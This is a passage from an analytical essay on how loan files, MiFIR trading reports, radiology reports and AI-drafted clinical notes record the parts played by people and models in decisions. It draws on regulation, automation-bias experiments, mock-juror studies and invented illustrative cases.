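In April the OCC also rescinded its *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which was more detailed still. It sorted overrides into those based on bank policy, information the model lacked and "gut feeling", and called for banks to track them by reason. It defined the low-side rate, the only one that matters to somebody in Reed's position, as the share of applicants below the cut-off whom the bank approves anyway. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank refuses.

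Some banks left their grey bands out of these figures. The OCC objected and recommended measuring from the top of the band, so that approving a marginal applicant would count as an override. Leaving the band out would have hidden the applications that depended most on both the model and the underwriter.

Even this guidance paid much more attention to disagreement with the model than to agreement. The OCC worried that excessive overrides would defeat the purpose of having a model, and both documents treated a high override rate as a possible sign that the model was faulty. A bank following them would ask Chen to justify approving Reed but not refusing her. It would therefore have good evidence about the cases in which the underwriter clearly exercised judgement, but very little about the cases where that is in doubt.

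### Earnest Operations

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, over lending that combined models, fixed rules and human discretion. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for discriminatory results. One model used the default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate "knockout" rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

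The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had trained a model on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and govern them more closely, but no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The allegation about training makes it harder to separate the person's part in a decision from the model's. If a bank builds a scorecard from its underwriters' past decisions, a low score may partly reproduce their habits. Under Regulation B, the bank would attribute the resulting refusal to the scored factors. The applicant's file would show no human judgement, because the underwriters had exercised it years earlier on other applications.

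A refusal under a knockout rule is easier to attribute. When one fact leads to automatic refusal, the commentary requires the lender to disclose that fact. But such a rule would probably fall outside the 2026 model risk guidance, which excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them.

The attorney general could pursue Earnest without working out how much the models or the staff had contributed to each loan decision, because a company is responsible for failing to test its models, whoever makes the final decision. Supervisors in several countries now also tend to start from the company's responsibility.

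### Supervisors and the accountable firm

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has declined to write special rules for AI. *AI Regulation in Financial Services*, a December 2025 briefing by the law firm BCLP, describes the FCA's approach as technology-neutral and focused on outcomes. The FCA relies on existing rules, chiefly the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for parts of a firm. The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026 to consider AI in retail finance, left both unchanged, according to *Report issued by the Mills Review* by the law firm A&O Shearman. A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI.

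On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms' trials of AI. It is meant to help firms apply the existing rules, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Prickett's *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (2026) describes the emphasis as being on consumer outcomes and resilience. O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) highlights the risk of depending too heavily on outside suppliers.

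David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects, and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability.

Canada's model risk guideline, E-23, covers AI and applies to federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, presents this as the date by which banks and insurers must prove how their AI makes decisions. But like its American counterpart, the guideline deals with managing models throughout their life cycle, which leaves the same gap for individual refusals.

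Some officials doubt that human review is much of a safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, suggest it is more important for firms to retain overall accountability.

There is a good case for this view. Reviewers get tired, work to targets and tend to agree with the machine, so having a reviewer may reassure a bank more than it should. The bank chose the scorecard, set the cut-off, hired Chen and decided how many applications Chen must handle a day. It can change all of these, and it has the money to compensate Reed. Dividing responsibility between Chen and the scorecard could turn Chen into a moral crumple zone or give the bank an excuse. From Reed's point of view, the bank refused her, and how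 it divided the work should not matter to her.

On this argument, a supervisor should penalise the firm for bad results. Attribution within the firm would then be a management problem that need not concern outsiders.

### Holding a firm to account without case-level evidence

This doesn't work well because the law doesn't judge lenders purely by results. Refusing a loan is usually lawful. A refusal typically breaks the law because of how the lender reached or explained it, and establishing that requires evidence about the process. Nobody would need that evidence if, for example, a bank had to pay a fixed sum to everyone it refused.

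Under Regulation B, for example, holding the bank responsible still requires finding out how Chen and the scorecard contributed to the refusal. If the bank tells Reed that her payment history was a main reason, but Chen refused her only because of her debts, the bank has broken the rule by misstating its reasons, even if the refusal was sensible.

Loan files can also reveal unequal treatment of similar applicants. Suppose another applicant also scored 184 and Chen approved the loan. The OCC's 1997 guidance told examiners to compare applicants approved through overrides with refused applicants from a protected group who had similar scores. If Chen discriminated, the bank would be liable, but nobody could establish the discrimination from the bank's overall refusal rate. An examiner would need both files and the reason for the override.

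Supervisors can find some failures without case files. A firm's general records can show that it never tested a model, as the attorney general alleged of Earnest, or that it gave underwriters 30 seconds per application. Approval statistics can reveal large differences between groups. Checking these records and statistics is probably the most efficient way to supervise a bank with millions of customers. But the statistics depend on the quality of individual records. For example, a bank cannot calculate an override rate unless it records the model output and the final decision for each application.

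The Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER made a similar point when the FSB consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. Its *Response to Consultation* warns that a firm whose AI works well and complies with the rules may still be unable to reconstruct a decision that a customer or court challenges. It distinguishes explaining how a model behaves from "reconstructibility", the ability to recover the links between the data, the model, the human oversight and the person accountable. It suggests that the FSB add a case study of a disputed decision, such as a refused loan. The response offers no evidence of how often firms are unable to reconstruct decisions.

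The officials are right that the bank should answer for refusing Reed's application, no matter how much of the decision came from the scorecard rather than Chen. A senior manager could accept a penalty on the bank's behalf without opening Reed's file. But if Reed disputes the reasons in her notice, the manager will need the score record and Chen's entry to check whether those reasons were true, and the bank may no longer have either after 25 months.

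## Trading reports that can name an algorithm

The notice from Reed's bank had no line for its scorecard, but a firm trading securities in Europe must tell its supervisor who or what decided on a trade, and can name an algorithm. This duty comes from the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), which has applied since 2018 alongside the MiFID II directive. The UK kept the rules when it left the EU.

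When an investment firm buys or sells a share, bond or derivative covered by the rules, it sends the authorities a transaction report. Besides the price, quantity and time, the report must identify the people and algorithms within the firm that were responsible for the investment decision and its execution. This requirement is in Article 26(3) of MiFIR, as published by ESMA, the European Securities and Markets Authority.

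### Fields 57 and 59

The detailed rules are in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017). Two of the report's 65 fields matter here.

| Field | Whom or what it identifies | When the firm names somebody or something |
|---|---|---|
| 57, investment decision | The person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell a particular instrument | When the firm trades for itself, or manages a client's money with discretion to choose the investments |
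| 59, execution | The person or algorithm that chose the trading venue, the firm to pass the order to, or any other condition of execution | When someone or something inside the firm made those choices |

A firm identifies a person by nationality and a national identifier. If no better identifier is available, it builds one from the person's date of birth and the first five letters of each name.

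The firm creates its own identifier for an algorithm. The identifier must be unique to the "set of code or trading strategy" that makes up the algorithm, whatever the algorithm trades. The firm must use it consistently for that algorithm or version. It must also be unique over time, so the firm cannot give a retired algorithm's identifier to a new one. Because the rule covers any set of code, a firm cannot avoid it by arguing, as Cigna did about PxDx, that its software is not artificial intelligence.

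These conditions still leave the firm some discretion. The wording does not make clear whether a firm that retrains a model but keeps the same strategy needs a new code. Each firm also assigns its own codes, so two firms that bought the same software could report it under different ones.

Under the regulation, a firm that passes an order to another firm can leave the reporting to the recipient only if the sender supplies certain details, including who or what made the investment decision. A lender that buys a SCHUFA score does not get comparable information about how SCHUFA produced it.

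When a person and an algorithm both take part in executing a trade, Article 9(4) requires the firm to decide which was "primarily responsible", using criteria set in advance. The equivalent rule for investment decisions, Article 8(2), covers only decisions by more than one person, not a person acting on an algorithm's suggestion. A firm could sensibly apply the same kind of criteria to both fields, but Article 8 does not require this.

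### One purchase under two sets of criteria

Eva Novak, an invented trader, works for a firm that trades with its own money. An algorithm with the code SIG07 suggests buying 20,000 shares in a chemicals company. Novak accepts, sets a maximum price and a deadline, and sends the order to a second algorithm, EXE12, which splits it into small pieces and chooses a venue and time for each.

The firm could easily defend criteria that give primary responsibility to the person who approves a trade or sets the limits for carrying it out. Novak could have rejected the suggestion, and her maximum price and deadline were conditions of execution. Another firm could defend giving primary responsibility to whoever or whatever worked out the specific terms, since SIG07 chose the share and the quantity, and EXE12 chose the venues and times.

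| Field | Criteria based on approval and limits | Criteria based on specific terms |
|---|---|---|
| 57, investment decision | Novak's personal identifier | SIG07 |
| 59, execution | Novak's personal identifier | EXE12 |

Both reports describe the same trade, but the first names no algorithm and the second names no person. A firm could also name Novak in field 57 and EXE12 in field 59, which probably matches how most people would describe what happened.

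Because the firm must set its criteria in advance, it can't wait to see whether a trade goes wrong and then choose between blaming Novak and blaming the software. This helps protect her from becoming a moral crumple zone, but the firm can still adopt criteria under which a person is always responsible.

Under the approval criteria, the report would name Novak whether she had spent an hour researching the company or accepted the suggestion in two seconds. A firm could use more informative criteria, such as naming the trader only when they change the algorithm's suggestion. Field 57 would then show overrides, but it still could not distinguish careful from automatic agreement.

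### Why supervisors wanted the information

The reason, according to the preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), is that people or algorithms that make investment decisions or decide how to execute orders "may be responsible for market abuse", which includes insider dealing and market manipulation.

Since an algorithm cannot be legally liable, the preamble makes more sense if "responsible" means that the algorithm produced the suspicious trades. The supervisor needs to know where the trades came from so it can question the firm that ran the algorithm.

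The code is most useful for searching across many reports, because it stays the same whatever the algorithm trades. Suppose a supervisor notices several purchases of different companies' shares shortly before takeover announcements. If one trader's identifier appears in field 57 every time, the supervisor may suspect that the trader had inside information. If the same algorithm's code appears instead, and it also appears on thousands of similar purchases with no announcement afterwards, coincidence becomes more plausible.

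Britain's FCA uses transaction reports to detect and investigate market abuse, monitor markets and supervise firms, according to its consultation paper *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2025). It shares the reports with the Bank of England, which monitors liquidity in important markets. The FCA makes "extensive use of the data every day", according to its page introducing the final rules, also titled *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026).

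These are uses of the reports as a whole. The FCA described the information on decision-makers as useful, but it is unclear how often the code identifying an algorithm has helped establish that abuse took place.

### How reliable the entries are

The FCA's published evidence on the quality of these two fields is mostly about people. In 2024, transaction reports named 35,316 different people as having made an investment or execution decision. Some of those names came from trading venues, such as stock exchanges, which must report trades by members that are not subject to the UK reporting rules. Venues submitted only 6% of the reports, but these named 10,663 people at 1,710 firms.

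The FCA described the personal data in the venues' reports as "prone to frequent errors", because the venues do not oversee the people concerned. Members were also sometimes unwilling to hand over such sensitive information. The FCA did not give an error rate. Its explanation applies less well to a firm that reports its own trades, since that firm employs the trader and assigns the algorithm's code.

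Firms must check their reports against their own trading records. This should catch typing errors, such as EXE21 instead of EXE12. It would not reveal whether Novak or SIG07 had more influence on the purchase, because either entry in field 57 is accurate if it follows the firm's criteria for responsibility. A supervisor cannot fully interpret the entry without seeing those criteria.

Comparisons between firms have the same weakness. If algorithms appear in field 57 on 60% of one firm's reports and 20% of another's, the first firm may rely more on algorithms, or it may have different criteria for naming them.

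### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's reforms and ESMA's latest proposals both aim to make reporting cheaper, but neither would remove fields 57 and 59. The FCA estimated that firms spend £493 million a year on meeting the UK requirements. From 3 April 2028, its new rules will cut the number of fields from 65 to 52.

In its consultation, the FCA proposed dropping fields 58 and 60, which give the country of the branch supervising the person who made each decision. It had used them in some market abuse enquiries, but not often enough to justify the cost. It had also considered requiring the full names and birth dates of decision-makers. Most respondents objected, citing cost and the risk of cyber-attacks, and the FCA did not pursue the idea.

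The larger change concerns reports by trading venues. In its final policy statement, the FCA introduced a code, NPEX, that lets a venue report that a person made the decision without identifying that person, though venues must still identify algorithms. The FCA thought that collecting personal data might be discouraging foreign firms from trading in Britain, and that the information might not be useful enough to justify this. It can ask the firm for a name when it needs one.

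These reports will therefore name the algorithm and leave out the person, the reverse of J. Smith's file at the health insurer. The change also makes a firm's criteria more important. If Novak's firm were outside the UK reporting rules and bought the shares on a London exchange, the exchange would enter SIG07 and EXE12 under the criteria based on specific terms. Under the criteria based on approval and limits, it could enter NPEX in both fields, and the FCA would learn only that some person had decided. A firm that wanted to keep its algorithms out of the reports would have a reason to prefer the criteria based on approval and limits.

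The new rules include another code for field 59, DEAU, for when a firm lets a client send orders straight to a venue under the firm's trading code. For these orders, firms currently enter NORE, the general code for an execution decision made outside the firm. The FCA wanted to tell these cases apart because it could not fully monitor this kind of access.

In the EU, ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), published on 2 July, recommends eventually merging three reporting systems into one. In the near term, it says national supervisors should stop prioritising some optional fields, including the short-selling indicator. Fields 57 and 59 are not on that list. ESMA wants to keep the data that supervisors use, but it has yet to decide what the merged report will contain, so the two fields could still change.

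Both authorities are also reducing how far back firms must normally correct reports, from five years to three. Firms must still keep the underlying records for five years, whereas Reed's bank must keep her file for 25 months.

### What lenders and insurers could copy

The trading rules show that a regulated record can name a model without shifting responsibility away from the company. Every report also identifies the firm that executed the trade, and that firm is responsible for the report's accuracy. A bank could enter its scorecard's code on a loan file without implying that the scorecard is responsible to Reed for the decision. This would probably cost little, since the bank's score record already includes the scorecard's version. The FCA's figure of £493 million covers the whole reporting system, so it is a poor guide to the cost of one extra entry.

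Trading reports record the investment decision separately from its execution, which is also worth copying. UnitedHealth's process has two comparable stages. Somebody sets the date for reviewing a patient's care, and then a medical director decides whether to end coverage. A record with an entry for each stage would at least show the patient that choosing the date was also a decision.

But the rule on primary responsibility would let a firm leave the model out of the record again. If UnitedHealth wrote the criteria, it could name the coordinator for the first stage and the medical director for the second, and omit nH Predict from both entries. Because each stage would have room for only one name, the record could not show that a coordinator had started from the tool's prediction and moved the date by two days.

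A supervisor could reduce the firm's control by writing the criteria itself, or by requiring the firm to name everyone and everything that took part. The second seems better for loans and insurance claims. It would avoid the artificial choice between Chen and the scorecard, but would not show how much each contributed.

The reports also go to supervisors, not to customers. This suits their purpose, since a suspected manipulator should not find out what the supervisor has noticed. A customer whose portfolio manager relied on SIG07 would not learn this from the report. Reed needs information she can use to dispute a refusal, so a field that only the bank's supervisor could read would do little to help her directly.

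Field 57 also leaves out some of the algorithms that customers deal with most directly. If an investment app recommends a fund and the customer taps "accept", the customer has made the investment decision. The firm therefore does not identify the app's algorithm in field 57, even if the customer relied on the recommendation as completely as Novak relied on SIG07.

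## Radiology reports when a model has also read the scan

A radiology report usually carries only the radiologist's name, even if a model examined the scan first. It has no field for recording whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. By contrast, a firm trading shares in Europe must report which of the two made the investment decision.

Radiology has unusually direct evidence about joint decisions because researchers can show the same doctors the same scans with and without a model's output. They have also tested how the output affects blame when the doctor is wrong.

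### One scan and its report

In an invented case, Maria Costa, a hospital radiologist, reads a CT scan of a patient's head.

1. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's image archive.
2. The hospital's software passes a copy to a model, which returns an output. This may be a mark on the image, a score, or an alert that moves the scan up the queue.
3. Costa reads the images. Depending on how the hospital has set up the software, she sees the model output before she starts or only after she has formed a view.
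4. She dictates a report, signs it and sends it to the doctor who ordered the scan.

The model marks a small bright area as a possible bleed. Costa looks at it, decides it is a flaw in the image, and reports no evidence of bleeding. Unless she mentions the mark, the report would read the same if the model had found nothing or the hospital had no model.

The report goes into the patient's record, but the mark may not. A hospital and its supplier can handle it in several ways.

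| What happens to the output | What somebody could find later | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The software saves it in the archive beside the scan | The mark or score | Normally as long as the scan |
| The supplier's own viewer displays it and keeps a log | Perhaps the score and the time, if the hospital can get the log | As long as the contract or the settings provide |
| The software displays it and then deletes it | Nothing about this scan | Until Costa finishes reading |

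The EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, according to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026), though the EU has since delayed the start of this duty. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, warns that harm from some AI devices may not become clear for several years. A patient could therefore learn of a missed tumour long after the hospital had lawfully deleted the log.

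If the hospital still has the scan and the same version of the model, someone could run the model again. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which tools and versions were in use at a particular time, which would help. But some models give different results on the same input, and a second run could not show whether or when Costa saw the original mark.

### Experiments on automation bias

Models can considerably improve image reading. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this trial and the main experiments on automation bias, which test what happens when the model is wrong.

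In the most recent of these studies, Taib and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten NHS breast-screening readers as they interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong.

Because the same people read the same examinations with and without the AI, the study measures the AI's counterfactual contribution. Out of 100 cancers that the AI misses, a typical reader would miss 29 alone and 61 with the AI. If the 61 include all of the 29, the AI accounts for the other 32, slightly more than half. This proportion is rough because it comes from medians for ten readers. Taib and colleagues also deliberately chose a set with many AI errors, so their results can't show how often such misses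 happen in a screening clinic.

The result also means that a hospital would need to save "nothing found" as an output. In these cases the model had marked nothing, and the readers did worse because of it. A hospital that saved only positive marks would have no trace of the model in the cases where it had led readers to overlook a cancer.

Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave written cases and access to a language model's suggestions to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One randomly chosen group received suggestions with deliberate, serious errors in half of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. The trial did not involve scans, and it had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the course helped.

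An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) shows how far experience protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

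| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are very large, but they overstate the harm a wrong suggestion does compared with no suggestion. The radiologists never rated the images unaided, so part of each gap may reflect help from correct suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of software in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Still, the experiment shows that a senior radiologist's signature does not guarantee an independent reading, since even the very experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

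Doctors may not defer to machines any more than they defer to human experts. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Long use of a model may also change what a doctor can do without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered only three months before and three months after the introduction and was not randomised, so other changes could explain the fall. If AI use did cause it, a doctor's unaided judgement today would be a poor guide to what that doctor would have decided had the hospital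 never bought the software.

Costa rejected the model's mark, which shows independent judgement but may make her look worse in court. If she and the model had both missed the bleed, nobody could tell from her report whether she would have found it alone.

### Mock jurors and the missed bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in a randomised study that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Participants considered a case in which a patient or family was suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality. In one scenario the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

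In some versions of the case, the AI had flagged the abnormality, and in others it had missed it, as the radiologist had. Some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. All participants then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met their duty of care, and the researchers counted "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff in a brain bleed case and 78.7% in a lung cancer case. Only half sided with the plaintiff when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, even though the radiologist's error was the same, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

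This may be reasonable, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has arguably been more careless than one who had no warning. But that argument is weaker the more often the warnings are false. If nine out of ten warnings on head scans are false, a good radiologist will reject most of them, and rejecting one that later proves right is weak evidence of carelessness.

Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. In the version where the AI had also missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the plaintiff, compared with a third of those who were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong. They may have reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if software that rarely misses one had missed it. On this evidence, a record that contains the mark but no error rate could be unfair to the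 radiologist.

In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the order of work mattered. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the scenario, in which doctors suspected a stroke and the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse.

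The 282 participants each read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

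The two versions differ in the number of readings and their order, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Participants may have valued an opinion formed without the AI, or thought that two readings were more careful than one. A version with two readings after the AI's result would help separate these explanations.

Participants in both studies knew what the radiologist had done because the researchers told them. In a real case, someone would have to prove it. Costa's report would not help her show that she had read the scan before seeing the mark. She would need a log or a timestamped provisional reading.

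These results also come from written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. In England, a judge normally decides a clinical negligence claim without a jury. But most American malpractice cases settle, and lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess what a jury would do. The results could therefore affect what a hospital pays even if few juries consider a case like this.

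### How negligence law treats the output

In English law, a radiologist who misreads a scan is negligent only if they acted unreasonably. Under *Bolam*, a 1957 case, doctors are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho*, decided in 1997, added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies when clinicians use AI. The law firm adds that NHS trusts using AI will have a non-delegable duty of care, so they remain responsible for it even if somebody else does the work.

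NHS Resolution takes the same view of *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, but cautions that no relevant case has yet clarified the standard for care involving AI. It expects patients to sue the NHS organisation that treated them far more often than they sue the developer.

**Rejecting an output.** Berz argues that doctors have no general duty to follow a model, even one that is more accurate than the average doctor, because it may not be more accurate than a particular doctor with a particular patient. Berz would require a doctor to justify rejecting an output only if the hospital's use of the tool was lawful and appropriate, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed the tool, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it had produced that result. Even then, a good clinical reason would be enough, though a general dislike of the software would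 not.

Suppose a doctor decides against further tests because a model failed to flag a brain tumour. Berz considers this decision reasonable on its face if NICE had recommended the model. It may not be reasonable if the doctor used the model outside its intended scope, ignored a known weakness, or overlooked symptoms that contradicted the result. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* likewise treats uncritical acceptance of an implausible output as a breach of duty, and adds that failing to use a validated tool may become negligent once the tool is endorsed and shown to be superior.

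Costa's legal position therefore depends on why she rejected the mark. Bright areas on a CT scan can be flaws in the image, and a responsible body of radiologists might well have agreed with her. But her report records only her conclusion. If the case comes to court years later, she may have to reconstruct her reasons from a scan she no longer remembers.

A patient would find it harder to prove that the software caused a miss. Experiments like Taib's could help in theory. Berz discusses an English case, *XYZ v Schering*, in which the court considered whether evidence that something had doubled a risk could establish causation. In Taib's experiment, the readers' miss rate on cancers overlooked by the AI rose from 29% to 61%, slightly more than double. However, courts are reluctant to infer what happened to one patient from figures about groups, and the defence could easily challenge a study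 of ten readers on an artificial set of cases.

### The dispute over keeping outputs

The main argument for keeping the model's outputs in the image archive is that they can be reviewed later. A radiologist comparing a new scan with an old one could see what the model had marked on the old one. If a cancer appears, the hospital could check whether the model had missed it or the radiologist had overruled the model.

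A hospital also needs many saved outputs to discover that a model performs badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge the model's performance themselves.

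There are reasonable clinical arguments against saving the model's outputs beside the scan. A mark is not a diagnosis, and a later reader may give too much weight to an old false alarm. The practice could also spread automation bias to the next radiologist. A hospital could avoid this by keeping the outputs in a separate log that reviewers can search but radiologists do not see while reading.

The legal argument against keeping them is harder to answer. If a mark that Costa wrongly rejected is saved, the patient's lawyer can show that the model was right and Costa overruled it, which is the fact that made mock jurors most likely to blame the radiologist. If the hospital has deleted the mark and the report does not mention it, the lawyer may never learn that the model was right. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the *Nature Health* study, says that if a doctor disagrees with AI and is wrong, "this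 will be used against you". He thinks the risk discourages radiologists from disagreeing.

It could equally discourage radiologists from mentioning the model, and give hospitals a reason to delete its outputs. This is an inference from how mock jurors answered. Bernstein and colleagues did not observe what radiologists write or what hospitals keep, and a hospital may delete outputs for more ordinary reasons, such as the supplier's default settings. Sánchez says the related prediction that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves is also untested.

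Hospitals also have some reason to save the model's output, because it helps the defence when the model missed the abnormality too. A hospital has to choose its policy before it knows which kind of case it will face, and a court would probably disapprove if it kept only the helpful outputs. The fall from 75% to 53% suggests that proof that the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the mark could also help.

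Deleting evidence also carries a legal risk. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to carry out the noise assessments the law required, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence about noise. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a telephone log was missing, but nobody had a duty to keep it, so the court did not hold its absence against the defendant. Berz argues that courts could treat missing AI records the same way.

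On that reasoning, if a hospital deletes outputs it has a duty to keep, a judge may draw the conclusion it hoped to avoid, but deletion is much safer if it has no such duty. Clear retention rules would therefore weaken the incentive to delete, provided they require hospitals to keep outputs for as long as patients can realistically be expected to take to discover harm.

Changes in who is liable for AI errors could also give doctors a strong reason to keep a model's output. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and to make AI companies carry adequate insurance, according to Bettelheim. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that Britain's Medical Protection Society (MPS), which supports doctors facing claims, has argued that doctors should not automatically absorb liability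 for a tool that somebody else developed or supplied. A doctor relying on such protection would presumably have to show what the product had done.

### The first NHS claims and the advice to write reasons down

In September 2026 Sokol reported in *Six rules for doctors using AI*, an opinion article in the BMJ, that NHS Resolution had received its first claims identifying the use of AI in a patient's care as a possible factor. He also reported that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had received referrals about doctors misusing AI. Sánchez's summary of the article does not give the number of claims or describe any of them. The claims may not concern radiology, and naming AI as a possible factor does not establish that it caused harm.

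Sokol advises that doctors should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation, other than that the system produced it, and should write that reason down. In guidance from the same month, NHS Resolution similarly tells organisations to keep clear audit trails, including how clinicians considered AI outputs, and to document any reasons for following or overriding them.

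For Costa this might take one sentence: "AI marked a possible bleed near the left temple; I judge this to be an artefact because it does not appear on the adjacent slices." The doctor who ordered the scan could then ask for a second opinion if the patient got worse. The sentence would give a lawyer evidence of the warning, but also give Costa a defence she might not otherwise have. Neither mock-juror study varied whether the radiologist wrote down a reason, so it is unclear how much the sentence would reduce blame.

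One objection is that such notes take time. A radiologist who reads 80 scans a day and spends 30 seconds on each note would spend 40 minutes a day writing them, which would use up some of the time the model was supposed to save. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who believes a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. To overrule the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy.

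Notes written under time pressure also tend to become formulaic. If a reporting system let Costa insert "AI output reviewed and considered" with one click, every report would soon contain those words. They would reveal as little about how she read the scan as the signatures of Cigna's doctors revealed about how they reviewed claims.

A hospital could save time by asking for a written reason only when the radiologist disagrees with the model. These notes would probably be more specific, because there would be fewer of them and each would concern a particular mark. But the rule would make disagreeing more work than agreeing, which would encourage the bias toward agreement that it was meant to control. It would also produce no note when the model marks nothing and the radiologist, reassured, misses a cancer. Software that saves the radiologist's provisional reading before displaying the model's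 output would cover those cases without requiring an explanation for each one.

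## Clinical notes drafted by a model and signed by a clinician

Costa wrote her own radiology report after looking at the model's mark, but many other doctors no longer write the first draft of their notes. An AI scribe, or ambient AI tool, records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note, which the doctor edits and signs. The model's draft, as edited, becomes the record, usually under the doctor's name alone.

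Other people then base decisions on that text. The next doctor reads it to learn the patient's history, an insurer may use it to judge whether treatment was necessary, and a court may treat it as evidence of what happened. A model's mistake in a note can therefore affect later decisions made without a model.

These tools can spread quickly. Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes a health system that offered one to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025. By the end of March, clinicians were using it for 20.1% of visit notes.

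### From the conversation to the signed note

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports mistakes that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, described correcting. In one, the draft listed a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Suppose a woman sees her doctor, Dr Lind, about tiredness, her husband mentions his kidney transplant during the visit, and the draft records the transplant as hers.

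An app records the conversation and software transcribes it. A language model then drafts up to four sections: the history, the physical examination, the test results, and the assessment and plan. Lind chooses which sections to insert into the note, edits them and adds any text of her own. Her signature covers the whole note, including the parts the model drafted.

| Version | What it could show about the transplant | What happens to it |
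|---|---|---|
| Recording and transcript | The husband was talking about himself | Depends on the hospital's and supplier's settings |
| Draft | The model put the transplant in the wrong person's history | Some hospitals and suppliers keep it, but the patient does not normally see it |
| Signed note | Only the wording Lind approved | Stays in the patient's medical record |

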